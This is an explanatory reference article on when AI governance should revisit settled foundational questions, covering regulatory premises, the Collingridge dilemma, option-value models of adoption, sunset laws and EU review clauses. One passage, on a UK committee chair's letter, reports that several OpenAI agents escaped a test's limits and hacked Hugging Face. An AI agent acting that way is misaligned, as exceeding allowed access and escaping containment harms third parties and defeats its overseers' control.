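# Reopening Settled Foundational Questions in AI Governance When Capabilities Change

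## What makes a question settled, and what can reopen it

Laws, official reports and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) rest on assumptions about what AI systems can do. Some assumptions affect only details, but others shape the overall design of the rules. A legislature that believes each AI product does one job will write separate rules for each job, and a regulator that believes a product stays the same after approval will inspect it only once. When AI systems gain new abilities, policymakers have to divide their time between improving existing rules and rechecking the assumptions behind them. Policymakers have faced this choice repeatedly in AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to steer the technology) since ChatGPT's public release in late 2022.

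A question is foundational if its answer determines how a whole set of rules is designed. The standard example is whether to regulate the uses of AI or the models themselves. For a tool that sorts job applications, a law on uses places duties mainly on whoever builds or runs the tool, and the officials in charge need to understand employment. A law on models places duties on a small number of developers, whatever their customers do with the models, and the officials need to know how to test models.

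The question of who must prove safety is just as basic. If the public bears the burden of proof, a product can stay on sale until somebody shows that it does harm, whereas a developer who bears it must provide evidence of safety before the product is released. Under the European Union's AI Act, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, developers of "high-risk" systems must complete safety processes before anyone puts those systems into use. Other proposals for placing the burden on providers range from written safety cases to markets in which providers would have to buy compliance services. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that these proposals all rest on the idea that providers know more about their models than regulators do.

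An operational question takes such answers as given and concerns how to carry them out, for instance what form an incident report must take. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK House of Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI both kinds of question in *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter of 4 September 2026. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, which is an operational question. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient, which concerns the choice to govern these companies by agreement instead of by statute. The line between the two is blurry, since a minister who finds that no reporting requirement exists has reason to ask whether voluntary commitments are enough.

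A settled question is one that a law, court, official report or stable consensus has answered and that later decisions take for granted. A settled answer may be wrong or unpopular, but people rely on it, and courts protect that reliance. In *Carter v Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a ban on assisted dying that it had upheld in 1993. The court wrote that precedent provides certainty but is "not a straitjacket that condemns the law to stasis" (quoted in LawNow, *The evolution of five legal doctrines in the Supreme Court of Canada*). *Precedent Revisited* (Parkes, 2016) explains that a Canadian trial judge may reconsider a higher court's ruling, at least in constitutional cases, when a new legal issue arises or when circumstances or evidence change in a way that "fundamentally shifts the parameters of the debate". This is a high standard, and new evidence alone does not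 meet it. Legislatures have no such standard to meet and can reopen any question if they have the votes, so any restraint must come from the quality of the argument.

Most of that argument concerns premises, the often unwritten factual assumptions on which a settled answer depends. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, borrows the term "imagined regulatory scene" from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. It refers to the typical situation that lawmakers have in mind when they strike a balance between interests. Once people adopt a technology that changes the forces in that scene, the balance can shift even if the statute stays the same. Kaminski argues that a feature of a technology disrupts a law only because lawmakers designed the law in a way that makes the feature relevant, so the same new ability can disrupt one statute and not another.

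### Capabilities and harms

A capability is what an AI system can do, alone or with tools, under stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes capabilities as "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, and warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how systems perform in the world. A test score is therefore weaker evidence against a premise than the same ability shown in ordinary use.

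A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A task-specific system does one task, such as scoring loan applicants. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* defines the term to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so different models qualify each year.

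Developers can make models more capable by using more compute, or computing resources. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the computation the model uses afterwards to answer or act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains came largely from bigger training runs for most of the past decade, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The report's example is a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that replied at once answered "sugar cube", while one that first worked through several candidates reached the correct answer, a coffee bean. A rule that counts only training compute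 would not register that improvement.

An identified harm is a harm from AI that somebody has observed and documented. Scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are examples, although the experts found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Because scams and blackmail existed before AI, analysts speak of marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow.

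### Identified harms or foundations

Some policymakers and scholars would put identified harms first, because there is already evidence of them and people are being hurt. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, lists several that are already happening: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that falls disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and face recognition in public places without consent. Existing laws cover these harms patchily, and people who fall into the gaps get no redress. On this view, the gaps stay open while officials re-argue first principles. Dickinson, who would have lawmakers do much less than the committee would, adds a historical argument in *Law Proofing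 the Future* (2026). Dickinson argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT inspired wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting special regimes protected incumbents, suppressed experiments and proved brittle, while the general tools of the common law were available all along.

Those who would revisit the foundations reply that enforcement does not fix a rule whose premise is false. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the regulatory toolkit dates from when AI systems were task-specific. An audit of a loan-scoring system has a clear target, a bounded range of inputs and results that another auditor can reproduce. An audit of a general-purpose model has none of these, because nobody trained the model for a particular task and each customer adapts it differently. Agents, which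 are AI systems that pursue goals with tools and little supervision, raise a different problem. Oversight under the EU's AI Act relies largely on reporting before a product reaches the market, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that many of an agent's risks appear only where people deploy it and keep changing after that. On this view, a policymaker who waits for documented harm is assuming that the harm will be small enough to correct afterwards.

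Few people hold either view in its pure form. The human rights committee starts from documented harms but ends at the foundational question of who should be responsible for them. Developers pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and the committee wants responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues reopen the premises but return to an old answer, that regulators should generally target uses and consequences. They would keep rules based on a model's technical properties for cases where use-based rules are impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the damage.

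*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, recommends targeted legislation for known risks and a new statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, while also calling on governments to "rethink traditional assumptions". It is the first part of a staged inquiry that leaves some questions for later reports.

People mostly disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a question is reopened, and how much attention it should then get. The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting while harm may occur, and either can be a mistake. The older Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects.

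### Four ways technical change unsettles law

The phrase "law falling behind technology" covers several problems that need different remedies. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguished four of them, with examples from railways to the internet.

New conduct may need new rules even when nothing in the old law is wrong, because the old law doesn't cover it. Railways brought physical dangers and concentrated economic power that no earlier statute addressed. Governments also sometimes legislate to encourage a technology, as when they subsidised railway track. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI models. No statute gave officials access to a model before release, obliged developers to report incidents, or let the government halt a deployment.

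Uncertainty arises when nobody can tell how an existing rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two different women, and it was unclear which of them a rule giving custody to "the mother" applied to. Following the philosopher Waismann, Bennett Moses argues that no drafter can rule this out, because situations the drafter did not anticipate can always arise.

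The EU's AI Act already has one trigger for reopening a settled question, the "substantial modification". This is a change, made after a system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses whether an agent that adapts while it runs has substantially modified itself. Choosing a tool from a documented catalogue does not count, provided the developer foresaw, tested and recorded that behaviour. According to the paper, the central regulatory tension for agents is how to treat adaptation that nobody anticipated.

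Rules can also cover too much or too little. Bennett Moses imagines a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep the park quiet and clean. It would catch a silent, harmless "bubble car" and miss a noisy "hover car" that passes overhead. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, has the same defect according to Wang and colleagues: it could sweep in a benign climate model and overlook a cheaply trained misinformation bot. (Some companies use capability thresholds instead, which tie a required action to a stated level of ability.)

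Obsolescence is the deepest of the four problems, because the rule rests on what Bennett Moses calls "a premise that no longer exists". When the US Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, broadcasters could avoid interference only by using separate frequencies, which was the main reason for granting exclusive rights to each frequency. Techniques dating from the 1940s let transmitters share frequencies. In medicine, regulators designed device approval for products that stay the same after they are approved. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) observes that a clinical AI system that keeps learning breaks that premise.

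A rule that fits poorly can gradually become obsolete. If a park bans cars because they are noisy, one silent car makes the ban slightly too broad, but the ban has no purpose once all cars are silent. Much of the argument over AI is about how close a given rule is to being obsolete.

### Four checks on a claim that a question has reopened

A premise is hard to recover years later if nobody wrote it down. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes a remedy that takes little effort. When a policy rests on an assumption, policymakers should label it as one and set out its consequences and the case against it. For example, a government whose plan depends on AI performance continuing to grow in a straight line should work out what it could lose if performance flattens. Holland Michel also advises policymakers to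 ask whose interests an assumption serves, look for alternatives, and plan for the worst outcome as well as the best.

The paper accepts that nobody can make policy for a young technology without assumptions, but says they become "harmful dogma" when the people who hold them refuse the honest challenge that Chatham House calls for. To correct the belief that AI can do anything a person can, the paper said that AI had managed only narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks. Less than three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading systems that pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software and answer PhD-level science questions. The paper's correction should therefore also have been dated and labelled as an assumption.

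Four checks help sort claims that a new capability has reopened a settled question. They were devised for this reference and have no legal standing.

1. What premise did the settled answer rest on?
2. Is that premise now false?
3. Did the answer depend on it?
4. Would a narrow repair do?

One of Bennett Moses's examples is a California statute of 1872, which conclusively presumed that a child was legitimate if the wife lived with her husband and he was not impotent. The premise seems to have been that only impotence or separation could plainly show that a husband was not the father. Blood tests began to appear as evidence in paternity suits in the 1930s, and DNA tests later made the premise clearly false.

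It is less clear whether the presumption depended on that premise. The presumption also protected marriages and children, and a legislature might still want to stop a husband from disowning a child because of a laboratory result. Bennett Moses allows for this but insists that such a rule would need a new rationale and a fresh weighing of the interests. In 1980, about half a century after the premise came into doubt, California amended the presumption to let blood tests establish that the husband was not the father.

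People who argue for reopening a question tend to rush the check of whether the settled answer depended on the premise that changed. Frequency sharing removed the main reason for exclusive radio rights, and regulators have since opened more of the spectrum to common use, but one can still argue that private ownership is the best arrangement for other reasons. When a premise proves false, the rule's defenders need a better argument, and sometimes they have one.

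In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard describe a range of repairs, from extending existing law by analogy, to writing new law, to reassessing the whole regulatory regime. Some statutes provide for repair in advance: a review clause obliges an authority to reassess a rule at a set time or after a set event, and a sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. US regulators of medical AI have chosen a narrow repair, the Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance how a model may change after clearance. Regulators still approve the model before sale, but the approval covers a planned series of versions. This assumes that the manufacturer can foresee the changes, which seems safe enough for scheduled retraining but much less so for a system that learns from its own experience on the ward.

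## 1974 to 2024: theories of acting early or waiting

A change plan approved in advance covers only the changes somebody foresaw. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought people could rarely foresee enough. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know what those effects are and be able to change the technology, and that they can seldom do both at once. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

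Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, too much depended on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, because technologies grow to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many.

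Rules become entrenched in much the same way. Firms train staff and sign contracts around a law, and courts build precedents on it. A legislature can amend an AI statute most easily in its first months, when it has the least evidence about which of the statute's premises will fail.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that nobody can prove a decision right in advance. In his view, people choosing a path for a new technology decide in ignorance, because they don't know the odds and can't even list everything that might happen. So he advised them to prefer decisions they can correct. A decision is "corrigible" if people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage in the meantime.

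Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many scholars cite the dilemma but few read Collingridge's advice for handling it. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs where the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown. His cautionary cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These projects took years to build, tied up a great deal of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure, so their owners could not easily change course. He accepted that small, adaptable systems give up economies of scale. By his standard, a legislature that doubts its own premises should choose rules that it can amend quickly and that firms can obey without spending heavily on compliance.

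Croy objects that nobody can work out the cost of flexibility when Collingridge wants people to take it on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that people who applied his criteria strictly might stop developing new technologies altogether.

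These objections refute the strict version of the advice but not a weaker one. Croy points out that knowledge comes by degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. When knowledge is partial, some flexibility is worth keeping, and the practical problem is deciding how much to give up for it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

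The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, published a method for valuing flexibility six years before Collingridge's book. They studied decisions about developing natural areas. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. An owner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The owner does not know what the land will be worth later but will find out before the second period begins. Preserving the land in the first period lets the owner choose again with better information.

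The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, applies this to a forest. Keeping the forest for both periods yields 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as genetic material, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it for farmland yields 140 in either case. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

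A conventional analysis compares the two commitments available today. Preserving the forest forever is worth 190 on average and clearing it is worth 200, so the owner clears it. An owner who waits and then picks the better course gets 320 half the time and 140 the other half, which averages 230. Waiting beats the best immediate commitment by 30. The OECD chapter calls this gain the quasi-option value, and many economists call it option value.

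Choosing between two courses of action after learning more about their payoffs is worth, on average, at least as much as choosing before. In symbols, E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]), where A and B are the uncertain payoffs and E is the average over what might happen. This holds even for an owner who does not dislike risk. Fisher admits that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, and that generations of analysts, including him, have done it.

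Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something from it, and the value also depends on which choice is permanent. People have used option value to argue for postponing action on climate change, since money spent on controls can't be recovered if warming proves mild. But warming is also hard to reverse, and it continues while governments wait. The OECD chapter concludes that analysts have to count both kinds of irreversibility. The same is true of AI policy, because a new regime is hard to dismantle once firms have built around it, and some harms under a failed rule are permanent. Waiting for evidence is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice.

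The size of the option value varies widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for a year before committing accounted for more than three quarters of what 158 respondents would pay. Option value therefore has to be estimated before anyone can tell whether it should change a decision.

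### Adopting a technology that may prove harmful

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth in every sector but might turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster.

Nobody in their model knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, at a pace that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. If the disaster arrives, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Damage rises in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. A planner who cares only about the average outcome should then let a sector adopt the new technology when

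αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is a stuck sector's loss over all future years. The sector loses the old technology's output and also suffers damage (δ) in excess of the new technology's output. g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the planner's discount rate.

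As g_N rises towards ρ, the denominator of the last fraction shrinks and the loss from being stuck grows without limit. Faster progress is therefore, surprisingly, a reason to adopt more slowly when damages are large. It also widens the new technology's lead, which is a reason to adopt sooner, but this effect can outweigh the first only over short horizons. When growth is high, a short delay also loses only a small share of the very large future benefits.

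In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. The initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. (A planner who starts at 20% would still put the chance at about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.) Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

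Private firms would move faster, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI sector by sector or, where officials lack the information for that, banning it in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk looks low enough. They add that governments should update such policies as AI becomes more capable and people learn more about the risks, so on their account the best policy includes reassessment from the start.

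### What the result depends on

The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption depends on disputed assumptions, including that damages exceed the technology's benefits in the sectors concerned. In sectors with smaller damages, faster growth favours faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. The summary of the 2023 working paper omitted the condition that damages be large, which the published summary includes.

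Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage grows with capability. In an online appendix, they hold damages fixed instead. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They defend the original assumption by arguing that many feared harms from AI become worse as models improve. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but seems less so for a harm like wrongful rejection by a hiring tool, which might become rarer as the tool improves.

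The argument depends even more on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η and the right side of the condition would both be zero, so a sector should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence about harms arrives whether or not anybody uses the technology, which he calls "lab learning". Arrow and Fisher had assumed much the same about land, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value*. Gans instead assumes that harms are discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If adoption is reversible, this favours adopting faster, and even a moderately pessimistic planner may accept an expected loss at first to learn about the harms. If adoption is irreversible, an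 optimistic planner adopts more slowly, while a pessimistic one may still adopt a little to gain information.

Gans and his opponents are probably each right about different harms. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but they reveal much less about how years of AI tutoring affect students' motivation. Anyone deciding whether to wait for evidence should first ask where it would come from. If it comes only from use, pausing deployment also pauses the learning, while pausing rule-making lets it continue if somebody collects the results.

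### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a settled rule whose premise may have failed. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any actual law. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the premise has failed. Leaving a failed rule in place causes 100 units of public harm. Reopening the question adds 10 units but reduces the harm from a failed rule to 20. A first-stage inquiry adds 2 units, detects 90% of failures, and wrongly reports a failure in 10% of cases where the premise still holds. The government reopens the question only if the inquiry reports a failure.

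| Course of action | Cost if the premise has failed | Cost if the premise still holds | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rule | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Reopen at once | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| Hold an inquiry first | 39 | 3 | 10.2 |

Reopening the rule at once is better than leaving it in place, even though its premise is probably sound. The expected losses are equal when 100p = 10 + 20p, where p is the chance of failure, so reopening has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds 0.125. A government that waits until p exceeds 0.5 will wait too long, because a neglected failure does much more harm than an unnecessary review.

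The inquiry does better still. It usually spares the government from reopening a sound rule, which reduces the average loss by 7.2. The inquiry itself adds 2 to the loss, and the failures it misses add another 1.4. The net gain of 3.8 is the value of investigating before deciding.

This assumes that nothing gets worse during the inquiry. If the delay adds a loss D whenever the inquiry correctly finds a failure, which happens 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9), the staged route has an expected loss of 10.2 + 0.18D. That exceeds 14 once D is more than about 21. Reopening a failed rule reduces the loss by 80, so the inquiry stops being worthwhile when delay removes roughly a quarter of that benefit.

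How long an inquiry can take depends on how fast permanent harm builds up. At 2 units a month this government has about ten months, and at 7 units a month it has three. Harm that officials can reverse or compensate later adds little to D, however quickly it occurs. So rapid progress in AI justifies skipping the inquiry only if it would also cause permanent harm. A government facing such harm can also reduce D with a temporary restriction that it can lift if the inquiry finds the old premise sound. This is close to what Collingridge recommended.

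### Lobbying, legal certainty and disputed odds

People with money at stake try to influence what an inquiry finds, but the example treats the inquiry's errors as chance. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's worry that interested parties can fund expertise unequally and that a few experts can dominate a field. In the 1930s, the findings of the leading authority on lead in the environment led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. If lobbying cut the detection rate in the example from 90% to below about 63%, the inquiry would be worse than reopening at once, even if delay caused no loss. Companies that dislike a sound rule can also lobby to have it reopened.

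The example assumes that reopening a sound rule causes a loss of only 10. The true loss may be much higher, because people who relied on the rule can no longer be sure it will last. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a *potential* extension of product liability. If reopening a sound rule caused a loss of 40, reopening at once would lead to an average loss of 38, which is worse than leaving the rule alone, while the inquiry would lead to an average loss of 12.6. Concern for legal certainty therefore favours a staged approach, unless announcing an inquiry is enough to unsettle people. Evidence from other fields is needed to show how real review procedures have dealt with this problem.

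Collingridge would have objected to the figure of 0.2 itself, because he thought decision-makers facing a new technology have no such probabilities. Decision-makers in AI policy certainly disagree about them. But with the other numbers unchanged and no loss from delay, the staged route has the lowest expected loss for any chance of failure between about 0.05 and 0.44, so people who put the chance at one in ten and people who put it at four in ten should both want the inquiry. They would disagree about D. Someone who expects severe and permanent harm within months will not accept a year-long inquiry, and option value cannot show which forecast is right.

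## 1976 to 2021: sunset laws, review clauses and reopened rules in other fields

In the worked example, an inquiry detects nine in ten failed premises and the government acts on the findings. Experience outside AI suggests that both assumptions are optimistic. Since the 1970s, legislatures and regulators have tried several ways of requiring themselves to review old rules, and researchers have counted the results of some of these methods.

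### Sunset laws in the US states

A state sunset law puts an end date on an agency, a licensing board or a programme, typically four to twelve years ahead. As the date approaches, legislative staff or state auditors interview board members, read minutes and complaint records, and recommend renewal, changes, a merger or closure. The body then closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. Under a review clause, by contrast, the rule stays in force if nobody acts on the review.

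The idea behind sunset laws dates back at least to the 1930s, when William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, urged President Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of creating it, before the industry it regulated could capture it. According to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002), Roosevelt laughed and did nothing. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and another 35 states had followed by 1982. Common Cause, the campaign group whose Colorado chapter had promoted the idea, reported in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) that a third of those states had extended their laws to more agencies.

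By 1990, twelve of the 36 states had stopped using the procedure. Reviews took a lot of time and money, vested interests lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and agencies that people had expected to close stayed open. In Congress, a bill to review most federal programmes at least once a decade passed the Senate by 87 to 1 in 1978 but never became law. McMurtry could confirm at least 18 states with active sunset laws in 2002. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only five states that had repealed their laws, but it uses a looser definition that includes states that merely attach end dates to particular statutes.

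Baugus and Bose also collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. Legislatures let 104 (21%) of the boards or laws expire. Ohio, which reviews large numbers of minor committees, accounted for 79 of those, and the rate in the other ten states was about 11%. But renewal often came with changes. In Maryland, a 2002 review found too few licensed electrologists (people who remove hair with an electric needle) to support their own board, so the state closed it and moved its work to a committee under the nursing board.

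Evidence about the wider effects is weak. The Texas sunset commission estimated that every dollar spent on its reviews earned the state $42.50, but it was assessing its own work. Waller, in a dissertation that Baugus and Bose cite, found no significant difference in spending between states with sunset laws and those without. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a study with Jones that used about 60 years of state data and associated sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. Reviews of licensing boards could hardly raise output that much, and the estimate shrank when Jones and Quandt dropped states that had no close match.

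None of these studies measured whether reviewers noticed that a premise had failed. Reviewers mostly look at how well an agency does its job, and an agency can do its job well under a rule that no longer makes sense.

### Review clauses in EU law

The European Union relies more on review clauses, including Article 112 of its AI Act. The political scientists Ellen Mastenbroek, Stijn van Voorst and several colleagues have studied how often the European Commission evaluates laws already in force. For their first study, they gathered 216 evaluations published between 2000 and 2012 (van Voorst 2015, *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission*). By the end of that period, the Commission had evaluated only 33% of the major laws passed from 2000 to 2002. Just over half of the evaluations looked at a law's effects on society. The others dealt with procedural matters, such as whether member states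 had put the law into their national codes, and would not reveal a failed premise.

Van Voorst's dissertation, *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission* (2018), covered the major laws of 2000 to 2004 and found that the Commission had never evaluated 58% of them. The evaluations averaged 5.6 on a nine-point quality scale. Outside consultants did markedly better work than the Commission's own staff, though most reports explained too little of their method to be replicated.

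Officials and politicians made documented use of few of these evaluations. In a sample of 220, the European Parliament had used 34 to hold the Commission to account, most often on laws that were already controversial. Van Golen and van Voorst, in *Towards a regulatory cycle*, examined 225 impact assessments, the studies the Commission prepares before it proposes a change to a law, and found that 33 drew on an earlier evaluation. An evaluation's findings went unused unless it was finished before the impact assessment began.

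Van Voorst and Zwaan (2018), in *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission*, examined why good evaluations go unused by selecting three of high quality and interviewing 19 people involved. The Commission had followed all the main advice on seed law and most of it on consumer protection, despite strong opposition to both. The researchers had expected opposition from governments, the Parliament or lobby groups to block recommendations. The Commission dropped the advice on animal welfare because the subject was not among the priorities of its new president, who had also promised to propose fewer laws. An official told the researchers that the Commission's top people almost never read such reports. Three cases from one department are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that low political priority can block a review as effectively as organised opposition.

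In 2018 the European Court of Auditors examined four Commission departments in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*. Of 34 recent laws, 32 contained a review clause, but the clauses used so many different terms that it was often unclear what the Commission had to deliver. Of 85 reviews with a deadline, 69 were late, by a little over a year on average. The Parliament put 17 of 77 reviews on a committee agenda within six months of receiving them, and the Council put 27, although members may have used some reviews later or informally.

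One of the auditors' examples is the EU's limits on car emissions, which rested on the premise that the official laboratory test reflected what cars emit on the road. In November 2013 the Commission acknowledged in its own review that the test might not do so, and that real emissions were above the legal limits. Two months later it published an impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions without taking these findings into account. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised the test and reduced emissions only during testing. The 2013 review had identified the weakness that made this cheating possible, though it had not uncovered the cheating itself.

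The Commission has since improved. Its internal scrutiny board found that, of the impact assessments it checked that should have built on an earlier evaluation, 50% did so in 2016 and 75% in 2017.

### Planned adaptation

A good review procedure needs new evidence as well as a set date. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call a programme "planned adaptation" if it commits in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and systematically tries to produce new facts for that re-evaluation. They looked for examples in the US government, mainly in health, safety and environmental regulation, by reading official reports and asking lawyers and agency staff for suggestions. They found 32 initiatives and judged that five qualified.

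For more than half of the 32 programmes, McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had changed any substantive rules. Six were promises of reviews every two, three or five years, with no sign that the reviews had happened. In other programmes, agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The road safety agency published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

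The five that qualified cover air pollution limits, air accident investigation, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The review process for air pollution limits is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine the science behind each limit every five years. EPA researchers summarise the evidence, and a panel of outside scientists checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews.

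The EPA redefined the problem of airborne particles over successive reviews. The original rules targeted visible black smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA began to regulate particles under 10 micrometres across and later those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without compulsory reviews. But the EPA repeatedly missed its deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

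In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule, which partly addresses Collingridge's worry about captured expertise. Congress, for example, made the air accident investigators independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on DC-10 airliners and critics accused officials of resisting the investigators' advice.

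McCray and colleagues noticed that the pressure for planned adaptation generally came from outside the agencies. Officials said they had barely enough money to write new rules, and a rule that may soon change is harder to enforce. Companies may prefer a poor rule that lasts to a better one that keeps changing, and public-interest groups may fear losing a second dispute to richer opponents. But McCray and colleagues also argue that a scheduled review creates demand for research, since there is little reason to fund studies of a closed question. California's required annual review of parts of its frontier AI law could have that effect.

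The survey was informal, covered one country, and did not compare the results of planned adaptation with those of ordinary rule-making. It does show that reviews are often promised but rarely carried out.

### Aviation's list of changes that void an approval

A review every five years is of little use if the premise can fail in six months. To address this, aviation regulators tie some approvals to events. Engineers use software tools to build and check the programs that fly an aircraft, and the DO-330 standard sets out when such a tool must be requalified. Zietsman (2026) describes this process in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* and would like AI policy documents to carry similar expiry conditions.

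| What has changed | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same tool version, requirements and operating environment | Nothing |
| The operating environment only | Prove that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | Analyse the impact of the change and qualify the affected parts again |

Under this scheme, a change of any size matters if it affects the link between the tool's output and the safety objective that the output supports. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so the approval lapses if nobody can show that it still holds.

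Such a trigger works only if the people applying it know what has changed. US rules let a manufacturer certify a modified airliner as an amendment to an existing approval unless the changes are extensive enough to need a substantially complete new investigation. Boeing certified the 737 MAX this way in 2017, under an approval from 1967. During development, Boeing engineers let a piece of flight-control software move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit, and key officials at the regulator did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

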